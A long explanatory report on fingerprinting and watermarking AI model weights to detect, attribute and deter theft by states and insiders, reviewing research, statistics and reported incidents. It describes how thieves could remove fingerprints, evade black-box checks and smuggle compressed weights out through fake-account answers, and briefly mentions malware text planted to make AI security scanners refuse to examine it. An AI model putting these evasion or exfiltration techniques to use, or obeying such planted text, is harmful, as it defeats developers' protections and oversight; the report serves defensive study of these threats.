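# Can fingerprints in AI model weights deter or attribute theft by states and insiders?

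## Marks in model weights and what they can identify

Model fingerprinting techniques identify an AI model by its own features. A developer either plants a feature or measures one that training left behind, then tests whether another model has it. If it does, the other model is probably a copy or was built from one. Researchers developed most of these techniques with copyright and licences in mind. They could also help deter theft by governments and employees, because a thief who expects the developer to recognise the stolen model and take action has a reason not to steal it. The strength of that reason depends first on what a match can establish.

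### Weights and who might steal them

A language model consists of a fixed design, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called the weights, which training adjusts until the output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. The American research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this makes the weights what needs protecting. They are the product of the data, algorithmic improvements and computing used in training. Reported estimates put the computing bill at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of that and needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief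 also avoids any restrictions and monitoring on the developer's own service.

The weights of the most advanced models run to terabytes, which helps defenders a little because a copy that large is easier to notice while it is being transferred out. Even so, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities by their people, time, money and access, and pairs each with a security level meant to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study about protecting research know-how, uses the same definitions.

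| Capacity | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
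| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale is cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do whatever an OC3 attacker can. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

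"Sophisticated" here means OC4, OC5 and the OC3 insiders with access. As a compromise, RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. For marking, insiders should be grouped with states, because a senior researcher has no need to break in and may well know how the company marks its models. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats, but they largely agreed that insiders were a serious one.

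### White-box and black-box tests

A white-box test needs the weight file, while a black-box test needs only the model's answers, which anyone can collect if the holder offers the model as an online service. Some methods fall in between. *EverTracer* (2025) needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which many services do not publish. A thief has no reason to hand over the weight file, so white-box methods are of little use when the suspect model can be reached only through an interface. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives this as their main limit.

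Terminology in this field is inconsistent. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), uses "model fingerprinting" for both planted and natural features, while other researchers call the planted ones watermarks. This section uses the neutral word "mark" for any feature of the weights by which a developer can recognise a copy.

Text watermarks are statistical patterns in what a model writes. In most schemes, the developer's software rather than the weights adds the pattern as it picks each word. Xu and colleagues point out that a thief who runs the bare weights with other software gets text without the pattern. Researchers have trained such patterns into the weights themselves, but the signal fades quickly with further training.

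### Four kinds of mark

To plant a trigger fingerprint, a developer writes a set of secret prompts, picks an answer for each, and trains the model a little further until it gives those answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports fitting 24,576 such pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. When 8,192 pairs were planted and the model was then trained on an ordinary set of instructions, over 60 per cent of the pairs survived. The developer can test a suspect model as a black box, by sending it the prompts and counting how many of the set answers it gives. A match shows that the suspect is the marked model or a descendant of it, which answers the question posed in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), "is this model fine-tuned from my model?"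 A prompt may work only once, because whoever hosts the suspect model can see it and block it afterwards. The test also relies on particular answers lasting through later changes to the model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tries to avoid that reliance by spreading an identity over the responses to ordinary questions, with an error-correcting code to fill in whatever is lost.

A parameter watermark is encoded in the model's weights. In an early scheme by Uchida and colleagues, described by Xu and colleagues, an extra term in the training objective pushes the weights towards values that encode a string of bits. EmMark, a later method for compressed language models, adds a signature after training. It selects positions by the size of each weight and how strongly the model's activity depends on it, and repeats the selection to find the signature again. Both tests are white-box, so the developer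 needs access to the suspect model's weight file. A match shows that the file descends from the one the developer signed.

An intrinsic fingerprint does not have to be planted, so a developer can use one even for a model it trained years ago without marking it. Training from a random start leaves statistical regularities in the weights, and some of them are very stable. According to one line of work in the survey, the spread of values in a model's attention matrices (the parts that relate each word to the others) hardly changes under continued training. Another method, HuRef, computes quantities that stay fixed when somebody rearranges the weights without changing what the model does. Both tests need the weight files, but many other intrinsic methods in the survey use only a model's answers or token probabilities, which they check for habits of style, recurring errors or distinctive reactions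 to specially built prompts. A match shows that the two models share an origin, meaning they were not trained independently from separate random starts.

The fourth kind, the per-copy mark, differs from one copy to the next. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that many of a language model's internal units can be reordered without changing its output, as long as the parts connected to them move too. The order can therefore encode a number. Two four-bit choices in each of 32 layers give 256 bits, enough to distinguish about 10⁷⁷ copies. The developer reads the number by comparing a suspect file with the original, which makes the test white-box, and a match shows which copy the file came from. Marking a 70-billion-parameter model by reordering took 37 seconds.

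A developer can also identify a copy from its answers alone if each recipient's copy has its own set of trigger fingerprints. However, recipients can pool their copies and look for differences. Nasery and colleagues therefore give every fingerprint to a random subset of the copies, so that any small group of colluders still has some in common. The developer then counts how many of each copy's fingerprints appear in the suspect model and accuses the recipient whose copy has the highest count. In their simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, this identified at least one colluder almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total. *BlackCATT* (2026) finds that putting a different mark in each copy is not enough to withstand collusion in models that several parties train jointly.

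### How strong a match is

Suppose a developer has 10 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the set answer to any one of them. There are 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten, so the chance of exactly five matches is 252 × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁵, or about 2.5 in 10 trillion. Including six or more matches raises this by less than a thousandth. If the developer tested a million unrelated models and required at least five matches, the chance of even one false alarm would be about 1 in 4 million. The developer can therefore be almost certain of a match even if half the prompts have stopped working.

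The 1 in 1,000 rate is the shakier of the two assumptions behind this reasoning. The marked model learns a set answer badly if no other model would ever give it, and its general quality suffers somewhat. As a compromise, Nasery and colleagues take the original model's ranking of possible next tokens, skip the most likely ones that together make up 80 per cent of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. The original model gave the resulting answers with an average probability of 0.014, 14 times the rate assumed above. At that rate, the probability of five matches out of ten is about 1.3 in 10 million. That is still strong evidence, but about 500,000 times weaker than at 1 in 1,000.

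A developer can also estimate the risk of a false match without assuming anything about the suspect model. The developer draws each answer at random from three candidates and keeps the draw secret, so an unrelated model can match no more than one in three on average. In that worst case, five or more matches out of ten happen by luck about 21 per cent of the time, which makes the test worthless. Using more prompts makes such false positives far less likely, and this is the best argument for planting thousands of fingerprints even when ten seem enough. For M prompts, m matches and k candidate answers per prompt, Nasery and colleagues bound the false-positive rate by exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²). With 1,024 prompts, three candidates each and half of the answers matching, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵.

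The other assumption is that the prompts are independent. If all ten rely on the same oddity, and a rival's model learned that oddity from the same web pages, then one match makes the rest likely, and multiplying the probabilities understates the chance of a false match. In the extreme case, ten matches are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance of a false match is 1 in 1,000. The developer can avoid this problem by drawing each answer separately at random, provided the list is fixed before anyone looks at the suspect model. Someone who picks prompts afterwards can find a few that fit almost any model.

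Per-copy marks need one more correction, because a developer who has issued N copies compares the recovered signature with all N, and any of those comparisons could match by chance. If q is the probability that an unrelated file matches one given signature as closely, the probability that it matches at least one of the N that closely is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the formula Fernandez and colleagues use. Their signatures are long enough that the correction hardly matters. When half the bytes of a 64-byte signature are recovered correctly, the probability stays below 1 in 10⁵⁰ even for a million copies.

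Intrinsic fingerprints involve no randomly drawn secret, so the rate of chance matches must be estimated another way. The independence tests in the survey by Xu and colleagues estimate it by simulating comparable models and measuring how similar unrelated ones tend to be. This is reasonable, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation.

### Lineage, leak source and thief

People use "attribution" to mean identifying the model that a suspect model comes from (lineage), the copy or person through which the weights got out (the leak source), or whoever took them (the thief). The statistics above concern lineage, except for those of the per-copy mark. Even a probability of 10⁻²⁵ in a lineage test gives no information about the leak source or the thief.

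A case that Xu and colleagues mention shows that a model's lineage, the source of a leak and the person responsible are separate findings. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, established the lineage by confirming that it was an internal Mistral model provided under early access. The leak came from an employee of a partner company, who by this account made the model public inadvertently. In principle a per-copy mark could have pointed to the partner, but not to the employee unless he or she had a separate copy, and no mark records whether someone acted on purpose.

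An ordinary mark is the same in every copy, so it can establish only lineage. A trigger fingerprint in a model running on a foreign server shows the developer that its weights are on that server. But the fingerprint would look the same whether the weights got there through a hacked network, a bribed engineer, a careless contractor or a purchase from an earlier thief.

Per-copy marks can also identify the source of a leak, but less reliably. A recipient who knows the method of Fernandez and colleagues can erase the signature without harming the model. The developer could then still recognise an unauthorised copy but would no longer know whose it was. Even an intact mark identifies only the copy, and someone other than its recipient may have leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which traces leaked copies among organisations that jointly monitor interference with satellite navigation, acknowledges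 that its scheme cannot tell whether the recipient or the issuing server leaked a copy. If an intruder steals the file from an honest customer's machine, it still carries that customer's mark. A state may even find this attractive, since the evidence then points to someone else.

Investigators must identify the thief from evidence outside the weights, such as access logs, network traces, informants or intercepted messages. A match can give them reason to investigate, and a per-copy mark can show them where to start.

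### From a match to a deterrent

A mark can deter theft only if a series of events follows. The stolen model, or something made from it, must become available where the developer can test it. The literature tends to assume that this will happen. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, suppose that a leaked model commonly re-emerges in a public forum or that the owner obtains it through legal channels. Both are plausible when a customer breaks a licence, but a ministry that runs the model on a closed network gives the developer neither opportunity.

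The mark must then survive the thief's changes to the weights, including deliberate attempts to remove it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten published black-box schemes and defeated verification almost completely in nine. People other than the developer must then believe the match, which is harder to achieve when the proof depends on secret prompts that lose their value once shown. Somebody must also trace the matching model to a culprit, and the culprit must lose money, liberty, market access or standing as a result.

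These links must all hold, so a thief who can reliably break one need not worry about the rest. A developer may still find a match useful when no punishment follows, if only to learn that its model was stolen. Deterrence requires more because it has to work before the theft. The thief must know that a mark might be there, expect it to lead to a penalty, and think the penalty would outweigh the value of the model.

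## Whether stolen weights turn up where they can be tested

Whether the owner of a stolen model gets a chance to test it, or something made from it, depends mainly on what the thief wants the model for.

| What the thief does with the weights | What the owner could test |
|---|---|
| Runs them privately for research | Nothing |
| Uses them in intelligence, military or hacking work | Usually nothing, sometimes scattered outputs, very occasionally the file |
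| Trains other models from them | Only the new model, if the thief releases it |
| Sells them | Nothing, unless a buyer exposes them or an investigator poses as a buyer |
| Serves them commercially | The answers |
| Publishes them | The file, and so the answers too |

### Uses that keep the model out of sight

A laboratory that steals a strong model for its own research can run it on a closed network, where outsiders can't test it. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, considers this use one of the better reasons to steal. He imagines a developer whose unreleased model makes its AI research five times faster. A rival that stole the model could get the same speed-up by running it privately, though it would learn little about how to train such a model, because weights reveal little beyond the architecture.

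Most intelligence and military work is just as closed. The output of a model that sorts intercepted messages or helps to design a weapon goes to people inside the same organisation. In hacking, some of the output reaches the victims, for example as phishing emails or malicious code, but the model itself can stay on the hackers' servers.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's analysts suspect UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of installing an open-weight model (one that anyone may download) inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group got free computing power and avoided some of the monitoring that comes with a commercial AI service. If hackers did this with stolen weights, investigators examining the hacked systems might find the complete file. A careful spy service would probably not take that risk with a model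 it had worked hard to steal, especially if an open model could do the job.

A thief can also use the stolen model to train a new one and release only that. The owner can then test the new model, but a match depends on whether the mark passed to it.

Banerjee suggests that another state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but he doubts they would be worth that much. He assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy them, and a stolen model adds little if open-weight models are just a couple of months behind. A sale would still increase the number of people who could expose the theft. Buyers would want to see the model work before paying, so an investigator posing as a buyer might be able to send it a few secret prompts.

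### Serving or publishing a stolen model

Serving the model to customers and publishing its weights are the only uses that reliably give the owner something to test, and Banerjee argues that a state has little reason to do either. If it serves the model, he argues, it must pay to run it for every customer, which a large developer can do more cheaply because it has more chips and more customers to spread the cost over. He says Russia, for example, could not match OpenAI's prices.

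He points out that a state has reasons not to publish a stolen frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Its diplomatic relations would suffer if the world learned that it had stolen the model from the United States. Developers would also tighten their security once they knew of a theft, so the attacker might have only one chance. And he thinks the developer could easily recognise a model that a state served or published, for example by using a trigger fingerprint.

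The cost argument does not apply equally to every thief. The developer has to charge more than its running cost to earn back what it spent on training. A thief has no training costs to recover, so it can make a profit whenever it runs the model for less than the developer's price. Russia might not be able to do that, but a country with large cloud companies might.

The thief also does not have to compete with the original in countries where the developer does not sell. According to US agencies quoted by CNN, Chinese firms use a grey market of proxies to get around American companies' geographic restrictions. In a country under such restrictions, a stolen model would compete mainly with local models. The developer could probably still test it, but might need someone with a local account.

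Banerjee makes an exception for a stolen model that was not yet on the market and offered the best performance for its price. Even then, he assumes that the developer would release its best model and win on cost. A developer that had held the model back because it was dangerous could not easily release it.

However, a thief also has the most reason to keep an unreleased model private, since much of its value depends on rivals not having it. The Cipher Brief opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls the theft of such models the real risk to American interests because they could strengthen China's military. If a stolen unreleased model did surface, a match would be unusually strong evidence of theft, because hardly anyone outside the company would have had legitimate access to the model or its answers. The owner might have to rely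 on an intrinsic fingerprint, though, because a copy taken halfway through training would lack any trigger fingerprints that the developer plants only in finished models.

The argument about diplomatic consequences changes more when the thief's own laboratories routinely publish their models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that China deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it, and that state policy and capital support the effort. A state with that aim does not need to make money by serving a model, because the people who download it can run it themselves or pay someone else to.

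Such a state would probably alter the stolen file, or use it to train a new model, and publish the result as its own work. Publication would then harm the state diplomatically only if somebody recognised the model and others believed them. Banerjee's argument therefore depends on his claim that recognition is easy. An untouched copy is easy to recognise, but recognising a disguised one depends on whether the mark survives.

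Publishing a model gives the owner of the stolen weights a file to examine, which a commercial service would not. A country whose laboratories publish their models is therefore easier to check, as well as more likely to release something made from stolen weights. The House Homeland Security Committee also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A model trained on another model's answers can behave like it without containing any of its weights, so the owner would need to look at more than behaviour.

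### What earlier leaks and thefts suggest

Banerjee thinks activists are more likely than states to publish a stolen model, because they may believe that everyone should have it. The best-known leak of this kind involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023 and offered to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the full weights. Meta could recognise the model without a hidden mark by comparing the leaked file with its own. But if every researcher had received the same file, Meta could not have used it to identify the leaker. The full weights of the leaked Mistral model also became public. Neither case is much of a guide to what states would do, because the people who leaked these models posted them publicly.

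Espionage cases are a closer comparison, but two well-known ones support opposite conclusions. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken records on about 22 million people, including background checks for security clearances. American officials suspected China. Criminals often sell the personal data they steal, but no confirmed sale of these records came to light in the following years, as one would expect if a spy service had wanted them for its own use.

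Hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, did turn up in other people's operations. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published many of them in April 2017. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, an espionage group that other researchers link to China, had used versions of some of these tools since March 2016. In 2021 another security company, Check Point, reported that an attack tool it named "Jian" was a Chinese group's copy of an American one. The group had obtained the original more than two years before the Shadow Brokers published it.

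A thief can use stolen personnel records without anyone outside noticing, but a stolen hacking tool has to run on someone else's computer, where defenders may capture a sample. In most uses, stolen weights are more like the personnel records. Even when hackers use a stolen model, the victim usually sees only the model's output.

Recognition can also take years. Symantec and Check Point made their matches years after the groups began using the tools, and the Shadow Brokers' leak had given them originals to compare. A developer already has the original weights, so it could act faster if it obtained a sample. The matches established the tools' lineage but did not prove theft, because neither company could establish how the groups had acquired the tools. Both considered it possible that the groups had captured them while the NSA was using them in attacks, without breaking into the agency.

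### Reading a mark from text nobody prompted

If hackers use a stolen model, the owner may obtain a few emails or pieces of code that it wrote. Trigger fingerprints don't help in this case, because the hackers have no reason to send the model the secret prompts. A text watermark is more promising if the developer trained it into the weights, but its usefulness depends on how strong the pattern is and how much text the owner has.

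Suppose the pattern makes the model favour a secret half of its vocabulary, so that 60 per cent of its tokens come from that half instead of the 50 per cent expected in ordinary text. In a text of n tokens, the expected excess is 0.1n, and the standard deviation from chance alone is 0.5√n. To keep the false-alarm rate to one in a million, the owner would need an excess of about 4.75 standard deviations, which takes about 560 tokens, or roughly a page. If later training had weakened the preference to 52 per cent, the owner would need about 14,000 tokens.

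Many phishing emails are too short for either test. The owner could combine several, but only if it knew that the same model had written them all and that nobody had edited or translated them much. Searching for thefts that nobody suspects is even harder, because checking ten million unrelated texts would produce about ten false alarms even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

A genuine match may not indicate theft either. If the developer sells access to the model, anyone with an account can get text with the same pattern. Criminals trade in such accounts, and *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average prices for stolen AI credentials more than doubled during the year. To rule out an account as the source, the developer would have to search its records and find that its service never produced the text. An unreleased model would have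 few legitimate accounts to check.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may give the owner a better chance to test stolen weights. An agent that breaks into a computer system has to read some of its files, and the defenders can decide what those files contain. In principle, a developer could plant secret prompts in them and watch for the set answers. Criminals have already used planted text against defenders' models. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes malware containing text that was probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to examine it. Using secret prompts to identify stolen models is speculative, though. The agent would have to write its answer where the defenders could see it, and a thief who found the prompts could block them.

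### Spies, defectors and seized machines

A government may also be able to test a model that the thief keeps private. A spy with access to the model could enter the developer's secret prompts, and ten might be enough to identify it if chance matches are rare. The developer would first have to share the prompts with an intelligence service, and the spy would risk leaving a record of the test.

A defector might instead bring out the weights file. Its size makes it as hard to smuggle out of the thief's network as out of the developer's, but part of it could be enough to identify the model. If the thief had not altered the weights, the owner could compare a few million of them with the originals and would not need a mark. Some white-box marks could help if the thief had altered the weights.

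Police who seize a server might get the complete weights, unless the thief has encrypted them. They can usually seize servers only in their own country or with another government's help, so seizure is more useful against insiders and criminals than against a foreign state. A state could also lose the weights to another thief, as the NSA lost its hacking tools. If the second thief published them, the developer could test them like any other public model, but it cannot count on that.

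A government that places a spy or seizes a server generally already suspects who has the model. The fingerprint helps by confirming that this model is the stolen one, rather than one the suspect built independently or trained on the original's answers.

### The public record in late 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers for the company, reported more attempts in the last quarter of 2025 to copy models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly. By the second quarter of 2026, attackers were taking companies' own AI systems, according to the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September.

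SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several extortion cases in which attackers stole models, source code and prompts from companies in North America and Europe. One healthcare company lost drug research and its own AI model to a group that threatened to publish both. Mitchell describes another extortion case, in which thieves took model scripts and source code from a company that generates media with AI. Neither account identifies a frontier developer among the victims. Ticong reports that UNC6508, a state-linked group, has targeted proprietary AI research, but does not say that the group took any weights.

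A later case did involve weights. In October 2026 intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks said the compromised data included model weights, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* mentions partly built models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the first breach. These accounts give no evidence that a state was involved or that the weights of a leading closed model were taken.

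Official accusations against Chinese companies have mostly concerned distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distillation in September 2026. According to CNN, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges used for distillation, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

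Far less is public about the theft of weights. Alper reports in a Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that only a few cases have come to light. She writes that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked five American companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights.

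None of this confirms that a state has stolen frontier weights, but it does not rule it out. Unlike extortionists, who tell their victims what they have taken, spies try to avoid notice. Some intrusions by UNC6508 went undetected for more than a year, according to Ticong. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet to protect an investigation or its reputation. Governments may know more than they publish. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has a classified annex, though the annex may not concern weights.

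The absence of a public case is strong evidence against theft only if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a state has stolen frontier weights. If a theft would have had a one in five chance of becoming public by now, the absence of a public case lowers that estimate only to 44 per cent. If the chance were nine in ten, the estimate would fall to 9 per cent. A chance that high would be reasonable if states usually published or openly served the weights they stole, but they have good reasons to keep them private.

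## What it costs a thief to remove a mark from the stolen copy

A thief who plans to serve or publish a stolen model can alter it to remove marks before the developer can test it. This takes computing power and skilled staff, and it may make the model worse. The thief also can't be sure that every mark is gone, because only the developer knows how many there were. Removing most published trigger fingerprints takes a tiny fraction of the resources needed to train a model. Intrinsic fingerprints look much harder to remove, but the developer needs the stolen copy's weight file to check for the best-tested ones.

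### Why surviving ordinary use proves little

People may adapt a model by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, training it on their own examples, or merging it with another model by averaging their weights. Each of these changes the model's weights and can wear a mark away by accident. Deliberate removal is a harder test for a mark, because the thief knows that marks may exist and picks the changes most likely to destroy them. The thief doesn't need the secret prompts to do this. Xu and colleagues define fingerprint removal as something that works without prior knowledge of the particular fingerprint.

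Designers of marks mostly test whether they survive accidental damage, even when they describe the test as an attack. For example, *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which presents a quick way to add trigger fingerprints, reports that the fingerprints survived compression and that most also survived further training on two public collections of examples, one general and one medical. It concludes that further training does not easily erase them. However, those examples are unrelated to the secret prompts, so training on them barely affects how the model answers those prompts. A thief would instead look for something that trigger fingerprints have in common and target it.

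In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both general changes to a model and methods designed to defeat fingerprints, and found that whether the same fingerprints survived depended heavily on the method. They planted three types of trigger fingerprint in small open models and assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the secret prompts. Further training on ordinary examples removed none of the fingerprints. Merging with an unmarked model gave inconsistent results, removing every fingerprint for one combination of model and scheme when the two models had equal weight, and none at other ratios. MEraser, a method designed for removal, stopped 90 to 100 per cent of the fingerprints. Fu and colleagues' own two methods, which combine the stolen model's output with that of two other models, stopped an average of 78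 to 100 per cent, depending on the scheme.

### Ten schemes under deliberate attack

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, the broadest test of deliberate evasion, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten black-box schemes. They assumed that the thief has the weights, can change them freely and offers the model to customers through an interface. They also assumed that the thief knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the developer's secret choices, such as the prompts. Finally, they assumed that the thief has no other model of equal quality, because a thief who did would have little reason to steal this one.

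The researchers planted 16 or 128 fingerprints in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly one billion or eight billion weights. They calculated the share of secret prompts that no longer gave a match after the attack. To measure the damage to the models, they compared average scores with and without the attack across four benchmarks covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia.

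| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Prompts that stopped working | Drop in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | A set reply to a prompt built from a template | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain&Hash | A random word in reply to an unusual question | 95–100% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | An unlikely but sensible word | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | A longer, natural-looking reply | 100% | About 5–10% |
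| FPEdit | A short phrase edited into the model | 90–100% | Up to about 10% |
| EditMF | An invented fact about an imaginary novel | 70–100% | Almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | A set reply to a string of near-gibberish | 100% | None or very little |
| Domain-specific watermark | A pattern of word choice in answers on one subject | 65% | About 8–10% |

The ranges reflect differences between models and in how strictly the owner compares answers. Evasion is harder if the owner accepts the set answer anywhere in a reply or asks the same question in several ways. An owner can use Perinucleus to plant thousands of fingerprints in one model, but that does not by itself make each one hard to suppress.

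Nasery and colleagues trace the failures to four weaknesses. Many owners check for an exact, memorised answer. The model is unusually confident when it gives that answer. Some of the owners' test prompts look unlike anything a customer would write. In the watermarking scheme, the secret pattern also appears in answers on other subjects, where a thief can study it. Fixing one weakness can create another problem. If designers make the model less confident about its set answers, for instance, ordinary training is more likely to erase them.

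The researchers recommend prompts that nobody can tell apart from customers' questions, and answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise owners to make the fingerprints independent of one another and impossible to discover by prompting, and not to rely on the model reciting an answer exactly.

The percentages in the table overstate the thief's success in some cases, because the owner doesn't need most of the prompts to work. If 95 per cent of 128 prompts fail, about six still match. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each prompt, as in the earlier example, it would match six or more by luck only about five times in a billion. The domain-specific watermark did even better for the owner. About 35 of 100 answers still passed a test that unmarked text should pass once in 100 tries. The answers aren't fully independent, because they share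 one secret pattern, but luck is a poor explanation for that many passes. With this watermark, the owner would probably still catch the thief by asking enough questions.

Where every prompt failed, the owner has no matching responses to count as evidence. But the experiments covered only small models used as chatbots, without tools or long reasoning, and did not attack white-box tests. Nasery and colleagues also name a black-box method that has none of the four weaknesses, but they did not attack it.

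### Serving a model and publishing one

The attacks in that study hide the fingerprint by interfering with prompts or answers as they pass through the thief's service, but leave it in the weights. This protects a thief who controls the interface. If the thief published the weights, the owner could download them, run them without interference and get the fingerprint's preset answers back.

The two methods of Fu and colleagues have the same limit, and they also need other models running alongside the stolen one, which roughly triples the computing for each answer when the models are of similar size. If the stolen model is the best in the world, the thief may not find other models good enough to run with it without making its answers worse.

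To publish safely, the thief has to change the weights. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that they removed trigger fingerprints with fewer than 1,000 training examples while keeping the model's performance. They could also transfer the result to other models without repeating the training. Fu and colleagues found that the method needed different training settings for each fingerprinting scheme. A thief who doesn't know the scheme has to guess the settings, and cannot use the secret prompts to check whether the guess was right. The cost is therefore mostly skilled labor for trial and error, since each attempt uses very little computing.

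### Compression and a forensic watermark

Some thieves will damage a mark before they try to remove it, because they compress the weights to steal them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into the server that runs the model. The attacker cannot walk out with a drive and has to hide the weights inside the model's answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days this takes is the size of the file divided by the amount of data the attacker can hide each day.

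These estimates assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and answers in which a tenth of the data can be smuggled weights. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, extracting the uncompressed weights takes about 118 days. Compressing them to one thirty-second of their size cuts that to less than four days. With text alone, the same compression cuts the time from over 16 years to about six months. If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, compression raises the text-only attacker's chance of finishing from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent.

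Compression this severe damages the model, so the attacker repairs it with more training after the theft. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its usual size. After they retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data, it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the original model's 56.5. They compressed a larger model to 2.26 bits per weight and retrained it on only 50 million tokens, and its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2. They estimate that an attacker could compress a model by 16 to 100 times. The upper end is less certain because they based it on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, without fully evaluating those models.

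As a defence, Brown and colleagues propose a forensic watermark, a parameter watermark that records when and where a copy was running. They wrote a 128-bit record into randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model and added an error-correcting code. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole record. They say the defence takes little computation and is reasonably robust.

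The attacker in that test only trained the model on ordinary instructions, and Brown and colleagues state that they did not test deliberate removal. They also report no test of the watermark after their own compression, although the thief in their scenario would compress the weights and then retrain on about 800 times as many tokens. The watermark might survive this, since each bit depends on many weights and random errors partly cancel out. Until someone tests this, the 3 per cent figure is evidence only about light retraining and does not show that the watermark would survive the theft they describe.

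### Intrinsic fingerprints

An intrinsic fingerprint is spread across most of the model, so a thief would have to change a large share of the weights substantially while keeping the model useful. The thief also has no planted signal to remove and no unmarked original to compare with the stolen copy.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) measured how long such a fingerprint lasts. Its basic test shuffles the internal units of one model many times and checks whether the real order fits the other model better than the shuffled orders do. Standard training treats all units alike, so the real order should have no advantage if the models are unrelated. The test therefore has an exact false-alarm rate, whatever data either model was trained on.

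A comparison of 21 models of the same design correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Meta finished Llama 2, or 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training. It still matched Llama 2 so closely that the probability of this happening by chance was below the smallest number the software could represent, about 10⁻³⁰⁸. GPT-4's computing bill was reportedly $78 million, so the same proportion of extra training for that model would cost about $29 million.

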